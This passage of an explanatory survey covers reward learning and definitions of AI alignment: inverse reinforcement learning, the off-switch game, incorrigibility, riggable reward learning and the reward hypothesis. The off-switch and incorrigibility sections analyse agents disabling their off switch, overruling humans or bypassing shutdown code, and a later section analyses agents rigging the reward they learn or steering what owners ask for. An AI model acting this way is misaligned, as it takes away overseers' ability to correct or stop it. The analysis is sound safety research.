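| Perfectly rational | Which actions are optimal | How the other policies rank |
| Boltzmann-rational, with known β | The ranking of all policies, and the scale | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Maximum causal entropy, with known bonus | The ranking of all policies, and the scale | Potential shaping and redistribution |

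A person who makes mistakes in a known way therefore reveals more than one who makes none. In the room, fix the reward for dirt at 0, and let v and c be the rewards for vacuuming and for a clean room. A perfectly rational person who always works satisfies the two inequalities of the exact test, which with c = 1 allow any v between −9 and about 2.1. A Boltzmann person with β = 1 starts vacuuming 65% of the time and, once halfway, finishes 97% of the time. From these frequencies the observer can calculate that working is worth 0.63 more than resting in a dirty room, and that finishing is worth 3.33 more than giving up. In terms of v and c,

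0.09v + 0.81c = 0.63

−0.81v + 1.71c = 3.33

and the only solution is v = −2 and c = 1.

An observer learns less from a single choice, as the block-stacking game showed. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac find the same kind of upper limit on the observer's belief whenever every action that is optimal for one goal is also optimal for another.

Even when an agent knows a person's whole policy, more than one reward can fit it. Skalse and Abate show that this ambiguity is harmless if the agent uses the reward in the environment where it learned it, because every reward that fits leads to an optimal policy. The guarantee fails if the environment changes, even slightly and in a single state.

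If the old vacuum cleaner works 80% of the time and the person's true reward is −2 per attempt, their behaviour can't rule out a reward of 1,000 for each success and −4,010 for each failure, which also averages −2. If a repair then raises the success rate to 81%, the second reward averages about 48 per attempt (0.81 × 1,000 − 0.19 × 4,010), and an agent that had learned it would vacuum as often as possible. Skalse and Abate prove that, after any change in the transition probabilities, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can be as far from the true one as their distance measure allows.

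This result concerns what the data guarantee, and few learning algorithms would choose such a strange reward. An algorithm that assigns each state a single fixed reward couldn't represent it. But that restriction is another assumption about the person, and it is wrong if they care more about failures than successes.

### When the model of the person is wrong

No simple model of human behaviour is exactly right, so *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines how much of the error researchers have to remove before their inferences about the reward become reliable. The amount depends on the kind of error.

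Some errors, such as a wrong β, do no harm because they change only the scale of the inferred rewards. But Skalse and Abate find that even a slightly wrong discount factor, or slightly wrong transition probabilities, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9, but the person's is really 0.91. At 0.9, the observer can't rule out a reward that gives an extra 900 for finishing the vacuuming and then subtracts 100 for every later step in the clean room, because the discounted penalties add up to 900 and cancel the bonus. At 0.91, they add up to 1,011, so finishing the job brings a net loss of 111. An agent that used this reward with the person's real discount factor would never finish vacuuming.

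Again, this depends on which rewards the observer considers. If the observer allows only one number per state and assumes a discount factor of 0.95 when the true value is 0.9, the two equations give v = −2.04 and c = 0.81. An agent with those rewards still cleans the room and has no regret.

Systematic human errors can mislead even this cautious observer. A procrastinator might have the usual rewards of (0, −2, 1) but start vacuuming only 30% of the time, while still finishing 97% of the time once halfway. For an observer who assumes β = 1, the only rewards that fit this behaviour are −4.3 for vacuuming and 0.37 for a clean room, with dirt at 0. Relative to a clean room, vacuuming seems nearly six times as unpleasant as it is. An agent that optimises these rewards leaves the floor dirty, with a regret of 6.3. Watching for longer only makes the observer more confident in the wrong rewards.

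Procrastination is common, and Skalse and Abate cite a large literature suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, which means that a reward loses value quickly over a short delay and more slowly after that. They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues on observers who are wrong about which options a person had, a mistake that is catastrophic in some cases. If someone vacuums because they don't own a broom, an observer who thinks they own one might conclude that they enjoy the noise.

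According to Skalse and Abate, the experiments in *Human irrationality* confirm that wrong models can cause large errors but also, more encouragingly, that the errors shrink as the models improve.

### The off-switch game

An agent's model of a person also affects whether it obeys them. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study an agent that has a plan but doesn't know how much the plan is worth to the human. The agent can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

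Suppose the plan is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. A human who always decides correctly allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

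| Human's error rate | Value of deferring | Value of acting | Agent's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 2 | Defer |
| 30% | 3 | 2 | Defer |
| 40% | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 45% | 1.5 | 2 | Act |

The agent stops deferring when the human's error rate reaches 40%, which is also the agent's own chance of being wrong if it acts. In general, when the stakes are equal on both sides, the agent defers only to a human who is wrong less often than the agent's own best guess.

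Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the plan could be either good or bad. This is because the agent learns from the human's decision whether the plan is good, and free information can't hurt a decision-maker.

The more an agent knows, the less this information is worth. If the agent in the example becomes 99% sure that the plan is good, it will ignore any human who errs more than 1% of the time. If it becomes certain, it has nothing to gain even from a perfect human, and any chance of human error is a reason to disable the switch. An agent that has learned all it can about the human's reward no longer has a reason to accept correction. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference, the title of an Arbital article that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch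 Game* (2024) cites.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the same point as a corollary and describe it as unsurprising. If the agent really knows what the plan is worth, it should overrule a mistaken human for that human's sake. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. This is a fair defence when the agent's certainty is justified, but people mainly want an off switch for the cases where it isn't.

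Designers can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible. An agent that is less sure than its evidence warrants asks about plans it should simply carry out. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human got the most value when the agent's uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from excess uncertainty was larger when the agent had more options. Their game also assumes that the human is the agent's only source of information, which makes waiting look better than it otherwise might. They acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information itself and then decide.

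*The Off-Switch Game* models human error mostly with a version of the Boltzmann model, and gives the agent a normally distributed belief about the value of its plan. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes both assumptions as typically unrealistic. It works out the agent's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the choice depends on only five statistics.

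### When the agent's model leaves out the truth

All these results assume that the agent's beliefs about the reward are correct given what it has seen. Suppose a programmer left out the possibility that the plan is worth −10. The agent is then certain that the plan is worth 10, and no number of presses on the switch can change that, because evidence can't correct a prior that rules out the truth. The agent concludes instead that the human keeps making mistakes.

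Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which an error in the agent's reward function removes its reason to follow the human's instructions. In one, the agent can take a risky action worth 2 − 52θ to the human or a safe one worth 1, and θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. With probability 10%, a programming error flips a sign, so the agent believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. It then prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so the human's instructions make no difference. There is a 5% chance that the agent has the error and θ is 1, in which case the human gets −50. This contributes −2.5 to the average, and the other 95% contributes at most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

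Adding a shutdown command partway along the risky route doesn't help, because the faulty agent has no reason to follow it. If the designers hard-code obedience to the command, the human can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it takes the risky route. The average reward is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the faulty agent can bypass the place where the command works, the average is negative again.

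Carey also examines rewards for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, even an agent without the error shuts itself down, and the human gets nothing. If the reward equals what the agent would have earned by continuing, even a slight gain or loss from avoiding the command determines whether the agent allows the shutdown.

These examples are artificial, and the size of the loss depends on the numbers Carey chose. They still show that the incentive to defer disappears when the agent's model is wrong, which is when the human most needs it. Carey argues that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small, verified piece of code being correct, rather than on an entire prior and reward model. His examples show how hard this is if the rest of the agent has an incentive to bypass that code.

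### Steering what one learns

An agent might also influence what it learns about the reward, even if the person's true reward never changes. In CIRL, this is hard to do on purpose because the human's actions are evidence about a fixed reward parameter θ. If the agent uses Bayes' rule with a correct model, its later beliefs equal its present ones on average, so it can't expect to move them in a direction of its choosing. This protection disappears if the agent treats people's answers as determining the reward rather than as evidence about it.

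Suppose an agent asks a person, "Do you want the floor cleaned?" and adopts whatever reward matches the answer. The person's rewards are always (0, −2, 1), but late at night they will say "leave it". If the agent prefers rewards that are easy to earn, it will wait until midnight to ask.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who will adopt whatever career goal a parent recommends. The goal of becoming a banker is easy to achieve and brings a reward of 10, while the goal of becoming a doctor brings 1. The child knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father "doctor", and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either goal. The child asks her anyway, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 they would get after asking their father. To end up with the banker reward, the child has made a choice that is worse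 under both rewards: asking the father would have been worth 10 instead of 9 under the banker reward, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor reward.

A learning process is "riggable" if the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects to learn, as the child's can. It is "uninfluenceable" if facts about the world that the agent can't affect determine the reward function, so the agent only discovers it. For example, if both parents always agree, asking either one reveals their shared opinion.

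Making a process unriggable prevents certain losses of the kind the child accepts, but not all manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a chess game, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards, so that it gets 1 if that side loses. The probability that its reward favours white is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards.

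Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a small grid, where the agent walks to a parent, then to a pile of money or a stethoscope, and loses 0.1 reward per step. They compared a standard agent, which adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, with a "counterfactual" agent, whose reward is determined by what the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. They treated the mother's answer as correct.

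| What the agent knows about the answers | Standard agent expects | Standard agent really earns | Counterfactual agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, but on either career | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent already knows what the mother will answer, but it walks to her anyway because the reward isn't settled until it hears her answer. In the second, it avoids both parents because, until it asks, it counts the money at half value, which is still more than it would get for the stethoscope. In the third, it asks the father because he is nearer.

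The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable, because an agent can't change what would have happened without it. But someone has to define the hypothetical situation, including what counts as asking and as a parent, before the agent starts. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is awkward for anyone who wants agents to accept correction, because whenever people can correct the agent, it can also influence the correction.

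### Stronger assumptions and richer data

One response to the planner problem is to examine the decision-maker's internal workings. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls. Only one unlikely hand would beat her, but her opponent Bob has been playing as if he had it. Alice may call because she wants the money and the odds favour her, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing and his confidence suggests that she will. The two rewards are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, one could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. A human brain has no labelled variables, so this method needs further assumptions about what the brain's parts represent.

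Another response is to learn the planner from data. One method starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues met significant practical difficulties when they learned the planner and the reward in separate steps.

Watching people in several environments helps more with the ambiguity that remains once the planner is known. With the old vacuum cleaner, the observer learned only that 0.8 times the reward for a success plus 0.2 times the reward for a failure equals −2. If the person also uses a cleaner that works half the time, and the reward again averages −2 per attempt, then success and failure must each have a reward of −2. But no number of environments would distinguish the maximiser from the minimiser.

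### What people believe about outcomes

People's choices also reflect what they expect to happen next, and those expectations may be false. *Choice between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a way to learn a reward from such choices. In its example, someone compares two short clips of an agent looking for treasure on a grid, where each step costs 1. In clip A, the agent takes one step and ends at the left edge. In clip B, it takes two steps towards the treasure on the right.

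If people counted only the rewards within each clip, everyone would choose A, which has a total reward of −1 instead of −2. But a sensible person would prefer A only if they believed that the grid wraps around, so an agent that leaves on the left comes back in on the right. Another existing model assumes that people judge each action by how much worse it is than the best one, and that their beliefs about the grid are correct. If someone wrongly believes that the grid wraps around and chooses A, an agent using that model will infer a large reward at the left edge.

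Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by its "bootstrapped return":

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

The function V is what the person expects to gain after the clip ends, whether or not they are right. Suppose two people both expect to gain 6 more after clip B. One believes in the wrap-around and might expect 8 more after clip A, so A scores 7 and B scores 4. The other sees a dead end and might expect 2 more after A, so A scores 1 and B still scores 4. They choose differently even though r is the same for both. The agent can separate r from V by comparing clips that end in the same place. These clips have the same V, so any preference between them reflects only the rewards along the way.

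The main theorem requires that some reward function represent the person's preferences between complete futures, and that the person compare clips by imagining how each would continue. The imagined continuation may be wrong, but its long-run pattern must not depend on where the clip ended. If both conditions hold, then whenever r and V fit the person's choices between clips, r ranks complete futures correctly. The method also works for people who count only the rewards within a clip, since V can then be zero.

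This addresses the confusion of means and ends that makes an agent climb a ladder and stay at the top, because the value of a promising position is counted in V and not in the reward. It handles false beliefs but not other errors. If a person's reward is r and they perfectly minimise it, their choices are consistent with −r and −V. Only the second condition excludes such a person, and that condition is itself a normative assumption.

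### Helping without inferring a reward

An agent could also try to help people without learning what they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an agent to increase a person's empowerment, which measures how much their actions influence what happens later. Its objective is

E[ Σ γ^t · I(a_t ; s⁺ | s_t) ],

where a_t is the person's action, s⁺ is a randomly chosen later state, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing the action helps to predict that state.

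Suppose a person chooses between two doors at random. If the doors lead to different rooms, the choice carries one bit of information about where the person will be. If a box blocks the right-hand door, the person ends up on the left either way, and the choice carries no information. The agent therefore has a reason to move the box even if it doesn't know which room the person wants. The paper tests this approach on a grid with obstacles and in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and reports better results than earlier methods on the synthetic benchmarks.

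The paper calls its objective "effective" empowerment because it measures influence under the person's current behaviour. This makes it easier to estimate, but it also makes the value of clearing a blocked door depend on how often the person already tries it. If they try the right-hand door 10% of the time, clearing it adds only 0.47 bits. If they have stopped trying it, clearing it adds nothing, even if they gave up because of the box.

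The paper also proves that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the reward the person can expect. The proof assumes a Boltzmann-rational person and an environment where every state is reachable, and it averages over rewards spread evenly across all states. The agent doesn't have to infer a reward, but the guarantee still relies on a model of how people pursue one, and it holds on average rather than for the particular person the agent is helping. More influence also isn't always better for a person. An off switch would give the toddler in the self-driving car more control over where the car ends up, but it wouldn't necessarily make the toddler better off.

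## Whether a person has one reward function to align with

An agent can learn a person's true reward only if the person has one. Every calculation about the room started from three numbers, and the alignment tests and reward distances treated such numbers as facts about the human. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis extends this assumption to all goals and purposes. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out the exact conditions a person's preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*.

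### From preferences to utility

Bowling and colleagues start with preferences instead of numbers. A history is a finite sequence of observations and actions, such as a week in the life of the room, and the person compares gambles over histories. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a utility function can represent such preferences exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

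- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the person likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the person prefers A to B, they still do when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

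The utility of a gamble is then the average utility of the histories it might lead to. Continuity makes it possible to assign numbers. Suppose a person is indifferent between a quiet week in a slightly dirty room and a gamble with a 70% chance of a spotless week and a 30% chance of non-stop vacuuming. If the spotless week has a utility of 1 and the vacuuming 0, the quiet week has a utility of 0.7. The two-query alignment test measured an agent's rewards with gambles of the same kind. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, so preferences determine a utility function only up to its zero point and scale.

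### The axiom about time

A utility for whole histories isn't yet a reward for each step. One could define the reward for a step as the utility it adds to the history so far, but that reward might depend on everything that has happened before. The reward in an MDP is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the present step. To get one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. Write t·A for a step t followed by the gamble A. For every step t there must be a number γ from 0 to 1 such that, for any A and B, the person is indifferent between

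- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise B;
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise A.

In terms of utility, this means that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ · (u(A) − u(B)).

Adding the same step before two futures can shrink the difference in their values, but it can't reverse which one is better. For example, suppose a step of vacuuming, with a reward of −2 and γ = 0.9, comes before each of two futures worth 10 and 0. They are then worth 7 and −2, so the difference shrinks from 10 to 9. Both gambles in the axiom are worth 7/1.9, or about 3.68.

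Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r with u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h) for every step t and history h. The discount γ(t) may differ from step to step, so using a single discount factor for the room is a further assumption.

If only the fifth axiom fails, the person still has a utility function over histories, and a designer can recover a Markov reward by adding the relevant history to the state. If any of the other four fails, the person has no such utility function, and adding information to the state doesn't change that.

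### A task that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of courses of events. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One such task has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state.

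Suppose a household agent sets out red or blue plates for lunch and dinner. Its owner wants the two meals to have different colours but doesn't mind which gets which. The table shows what happens if the designer gives a reward of 1 for red at lunch and 1 for blue at dinner, with γ = 0.9 and starting at lunch.

| Lunch | Dinner | Acceptable to the owner | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | 10 |
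| Blue | Red | Yes | 0 |
| Red | Red | No | 5.26 |
| Blue | Blue | No | 4.74 |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to 10, and so do the values of the other two. The two totals would be equal whatever the rewards were, because each pair of policies includes both colours at lunch and both at dinner. So the acceptable policies can't both be better than both of the others.

These preferences break the fifth axiom because the owner prefers blue plates at dinner after red plates at lunch, and red plates after blue. If the state at dinner includes the colour of the lunch plates, a reward of 1 for contrasting colours solves the problem. Including the last move in the state similarly solves another example from Abel and colleagues, in which an agent may move in any direction on a grid as long as it never changes direction.

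Tolerating some regret can also help. If the owner accepts every policy except blue plates at both meals, no reward function makes exactly the three acceptable policies optimal. But with a reward of 1 for each meal on a red plate, the acceptable policies have regrets of at most 5.26, while using blue plates at both meals has a regret of 10. With a tolerance of 6, only the three acceptable policies therefore count as aligned.

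In a second kind of counterexample, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never enters, and the designer wants only one to count as acceptable. No reward can give them different values from the starting state. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming that policies that produce the same histories are equally good. Adding detail to the state doesn't help, but ε-value alignment can distinguish the two policies because it also covers unreachable states.

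Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, to see how common inexpressible tasks are in small environments, which usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real people's wishes aren't random sets of policies, so we can't infer from these results how often a real aim would be inexpressible. For any given task in a small environment, a designer can use linear programming to find a suitable reward or show that none exists. But a task may have a suitable reward in each of two houses and still have no single reward that works in both.

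### Several aims at once

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies as the person would, since a trained agent often ends up with a policy that isn't optimal. (It is easy to make one chosen policy optimal by rewarding each action it takes.) They prove that if a person has several reward functions to balance, a single Markov reward can reproduce the person's ranking only if a fixed weighted sum of those functions gives the same ranking.

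Suppose one reward measures cleanliness and another measures quiet. Policy A has expected totals of 10 and 0, policy B has 0 and 10, and policy C has 5 and 5. A person who judges a policy by whichever total is lower prefers C to both A and B. But under any weighted sum of the two rewards, C's value is the average of A's and B's, so it can't be higher than both.

A richer state doesn't remove this problem, because the preferences violate independence. The person is indifferent between A and B but prefers a coin toss between them, since its expected totals are 5 and 5. If they instead cared about the lower total in the history that actually happens, the coin toss would be no better than A or B, and a state that kept track of both totals would solve the problem.

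A limit on an average causes a similar problem. Suppose a person wants as much cleaning as possible, provided the expected noise is at most 1. They prefer a policy with 1 unit of cleaning and no noise to one with 3 units of cleaning and 2 of noise, because the second breaks the limit. But if a fair coin decides between following the policy and doing nothing, the second policy gives an average of 1.5 units of cleaning and 1 of noise. This is within the limit, so the person now prefers it to the first, which averages 0.5 units of cleaning. Bowling and colleagues use a similar reversal to argue that objectives of this kind fall outside what they mean by goals. Their position is reasonable here, since the person accepts a noisy day only because the coin might have landed the other way. But it defends the reward hypothesis by excluding an aim that people might have.

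Strict priorities violate continuity. If safety always comes first, no amount of extra cleaning can make up for even a tiny increase in the risk of injury, so there is no break-even probability.

Some instructions concern what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward can express an instruction like this in any given environment, but no single reward can express it in all environments, except in trivial cases. A designer could add a label to the state that records whether the agent can still return, but someone would have to work out that label again for each environment.

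### Aversion to risk

A person might prefer a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this with a utility that rises more slowly as the total reward grows, such as the square root of the total. The sure reward then has a utility of 2.24, and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66.

Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards can't represent a utility equal to the square root of total reward. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank every conceivable course of events in the same order, their totals can differ only in zero point and scale. Taking the square root changes more than that, because the utility a step adds then depends on what came before. An extra 5 adds 2.24 to the square root for someone who has nothing, but only 1 for someone who already has 4.

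A richer state does help here. Without discounting, the designer can add the total so far to the state and make the reward for each step equal to the increase in the square root of that total. Skalse and Abate note a related exception to their theorem for tree-shaped environments, where the route to each state can already be read from the state itself.

Penalising variance is harder to repair. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If the penalty on variance is large enough, its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They treat this as a violation of the fifth axiom and add the number received to the state. That makes this policy optimal, but it doesn't reproduce the person's whole ranking. Suppose the penalty is three times the variance. A sure 10 scores 10 and a sure 0 scores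 0, but an even chance of the two scores 5 − 75 = −70. The person prefers 10 to 0, yet also prefers a sure 0 to an even chance of 0 or 10, which violates independence.

### Values without a common scale

Completeness fails if a person can't compare two options. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) bases an objection on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. On this view, there are no correct weights for a content moderator to find when balancing free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy.

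*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If they were indifferent, a slightly higher salary in one country would decide it. If it doesn't, they have what the paper calls a preferential gap. The paper also cites experiments that found incomplete preferences in real people, so the objection doesn't depend only on Berlin's philosophy.

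One argument for completeness is that other people can exploit someone whose preferences have gaps. Suppose a person can't compare a job abroad with a job at home, whether or not the home job comes with a small bonus. They might swap the home job with the bonus for the job abroad, and then swap that for the home job without the bonus. They end up worse off, although neither swap was for something they considered worse. *Beyond Preferences* endorses Thornley's answer that the person can refuse any option worse than one they have already given up, which blocks the second swap. If this is right, a rational person doesn't need complete preferences, and so doesn't need a utility function.

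The usual technical reply is to give the agent several rewards, or a range of weights, and let it leave some options unranked. Suppose a person accepts any weight from 0.3 to 0.7 on cleanliness and puts the rest on quiet. Option A scores 10 on cleanliness and 0 on quiet, option B scores 0 and 10, and a lazy policy scores 2 on both. At every accepted weight, A and B are each worth at least 3 and the lazy policy is worth 2, so an aligned agent can still rule out the lazy policy. But the regret of A varies from 0 to 4 depending on the weight, so there is no definite answer to whether A is within a tolerance of 1.

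Spizzirri replies that the agent must eventually choose, so it has to use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a human every time. An arbitrary choice seems less harmful than he suggests, because if the person's values don't rank A and B, neither choice goes against those values. *Beyond Preferences* identifies a more serious danger, that an agent with a complete ranking might keep pushing people towards one option before they have formed a preference.

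The paper also concedes that people are usually willing to trade their values off within a particular task or role, so a local utility function can work there. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people supervise. But combining these local functions can give an agent a reason to influence what it is asked to do. If it earns 10 for a cleaning request and 4 for a cooking request, and maximises its total reward, it has an incentive to persuade its owner to ask for cleaning. *Beyond Preferences* suggests not ranking outcomes from different sequences of tasks against each other, though it says nobody yet knows how to build this into agents at scale.

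### From what people choose to what an agent should do

Even if a person's choices satisfy all five axioms, they only show what the person prefers in fact. Spizzirri invokes David Hume's argument that no set of facts alone can establish what ought to happen. Someone who picks one option over another may be acting on a deep ethical commitment or a passing whim, copying other people, or misunderstanding the options. More data on their choices wouldn't settle which of these an agent should respect.

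A designer could assume that people have utility functions and use data to estimate them, as in an assistance game. Spizzirri objects that this assumption is a value judgment. That seems right, but any account of what an agent should do needs a value judgment, and this one, that the agent should serve the person's considered preferences, is easy to state. Bowling and colleagues distinguish a person's goals from their behaviour in pursuing them. A procrastinator can have a consistent goal of living in a clean room while putting off cleaning it.

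The definition places no limits on what the person may want. An agent could have zero regret under the reward function of someone who enjoys waking the neighbours with a vacuum cleaner. *Beyond Preferences* points out that expected utility theory requires preferences to be consistent with one another but doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. The paper proposes that an agent should instead meet the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on these standards. A defender can reply that alignment with a person was never meant to be a complete theory of ethics, but this means accepting that an agent can be aligned without being good.

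A reward function also leaves out a person's reasons. According to *Beyond Preferences*, people first evaluate the options by separate concepts such as helpfulness or honesty, then weigh these evaluations against each other where they can, and finally decide. A reward function represents at most the result of the weighing. That may be enough for familiar choices, but it gives an agent little guidance when a new option changes which concepts are relevant.

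### Reward in the brain

Psychologists and neuroscientists also use the word "reward", which might suggest that a person's true reward function is in their brain. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin asks whether an agent should align with that function. He takes it to be a person's innate tendency to treat certain things as valuable when learning what else to value. In this function, food and some kinds of social contact have positive values, and injury and illness have negative ones. People have to learn to value books, sports and particular friends.

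Butlin's test is whether a life that scored highly on this function would be good for the person living it. There is some reason to think it would, since a high-reward life would probably include food, good relationships and little physical suffering. If making progress in learning is also rewarding, as some researchers think, it would include knowledge and new abilities too.

Organisms generate their reward signals internally, so on one view of what counts as the agent, electrically stimulating the brain could produce a high-reward life. Many philosophers would deny that such a life is good. People also seem to have several systems for learning values, and if these use different reward functions, no single function is the person's reward function. Butlin adds that reinforcement learning may be a poor model of human choice, in which case people may have no reward function at all.

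The formal definitions of alignment can avoid this objection because they don't mention the brain. Their reward function is whatever ranks outcomes correctly for the person. *Beyond Preferences* criticizes AI researchers for often using "reward" to mean different things, including intrinsic desirability, a biological learning signal and a goal. But if the biological meaning isn't the intended one, researchers can't use neuroscience to identify the true reward function.

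### Two people and one agent

Suppose two people share the room. Ana has the usual rewards of 0 for dirt, −2 for vacuuming and 1 for a clean room. Ben's are 0, −10 and 1. If the room starts dirty, cleaning is worth 6.3 to Ana and −0.9 to Ben, and leaving the dirt is worth 0 to both. No policy is optimal for both. Cleaning gives Ben a regret of 0.9, and never cleaning gives Ana a regret of 6.3.

The theorem about weighted sums applies here too, and Skalse and Abate compare it to one by the economist John Harsanyi. He showed that if a group's preferences have a utility function, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever each member's expected utility is the same under both, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. With equal weights, cleaning has an average value of 2.7, so the agent should clean. But a person's preferences don't determine the scale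 of their utility. Multiplying Ben's rewards by 10 leaves his preferences unchanged, but cleaning now has an average value of −1.35, so the agent should leave the dirt. Equal weights are therefore meaningful only once someone has decided how to compare Ana's units with Ben's. If Ana and Ben want the agent to prioritize whoever is worse off, a single Markov reward usually can't express that either.

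A defender can say that the definition covers alignment with one person, and that combining people's interests is a separate problem. This is a fair answer for a personal assistant, but what an agent should do for a whole household depends on how its members' interests are combined. *Beyond Preferences* argues for negotiated standards partly because people's interests differ.

### The reward as a modelling device

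Defenders of the definition can accept much of this criticism. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to do a task. They separate what the task is from how Alice should convey it, and suggest that reward concerns only the second. Alice may think of her task as a rule or a set of acceptable behaviours, and use reward to express it to Bob, who maximises reward.

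On this view, nobody needs to have a reward function in their head. The rewards 0, −2 and 1 are right for the room if they rank the policies as the human would after careful thought. The definition can be useful even if it isn't literally true of anyone. Every plausible reward function for the room would give a large regret to the robot that keeps dumping out its dirt, so we can judge that robot without finding the one true reward function.

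This defence changes the meaning of some earlier results. CIRL, for instance, has a single true θ. But if a reward is only a summary of someone's preferences, several values of θ may be equally good, or there may be only a best approximation. It would then matter how much a person could lose from the approximation, which Skalse and Abate list as an open question for people with several aims. Until that is answered, the view of reward as a modelling device is easiest to defend for narrow tasks, where a designer can check the ranking of policies directly.

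### Experiments with two reward functions

Some researchers who study how people work with robots don't assume a true reward at all. Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, give the human and the robot a reward function each and study what happens when the two differ. They used the task of searching buildings for threats, where an adviser recommends whether to deploy an armoured robot. Each party's reward is

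−w · (health lost) − (1 − w) · (time lost),

where w is the weight that party puts on health.

In the simulated version by Bhat and colleagues, meeting a threat without protection reduces health by 10 units, and deploying the armour takes 10 units of time. Deploying it is worthwhile if the probability of a threat is above 25% when w = 0.8, or above 67% when w = 0.6. At a probability of 50%, the two parties disagree about whether to deploy the armour, but neither is wrong about a true reward.

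Bhat, Shi and colleagues tested three kinds of adviser in two experiments with 54 participants in total. One assumed that the person's reward was the same as its own. Another learned the person's weight and used it to predict their trust and behaviour, but still optimised its own reward. The third learned the person's weight and adopted it. The participants knew the team's general objectives but decided for themselves how to balance health and time. They rated their trust in the adviser after each building.

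In the first experiment, the advisers started with an estimate of people's weights based on earlier data, and adopting the person's reward brought no apparent benefit. In the second, they started with no such information, and participants had more trust in the adviser that adopted their reward and thought it performed better, though the team's objective performance was about the same. The method assumes that each participant has a single fixed weight and chooses in a Boltzmann-rational way when not following the advice. It therefore measures the effect of matching a fitted reward, which may not capture everything the participant cares about.

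## Dynamic reward MDPs: eight definitions for a human whose reward changes

Every definition of alignment so far measures the agent against a reward function that stays the same while the agent acts. In CIRL, θ is static. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let it change between rounds, but the agent cannot affect how it changes.

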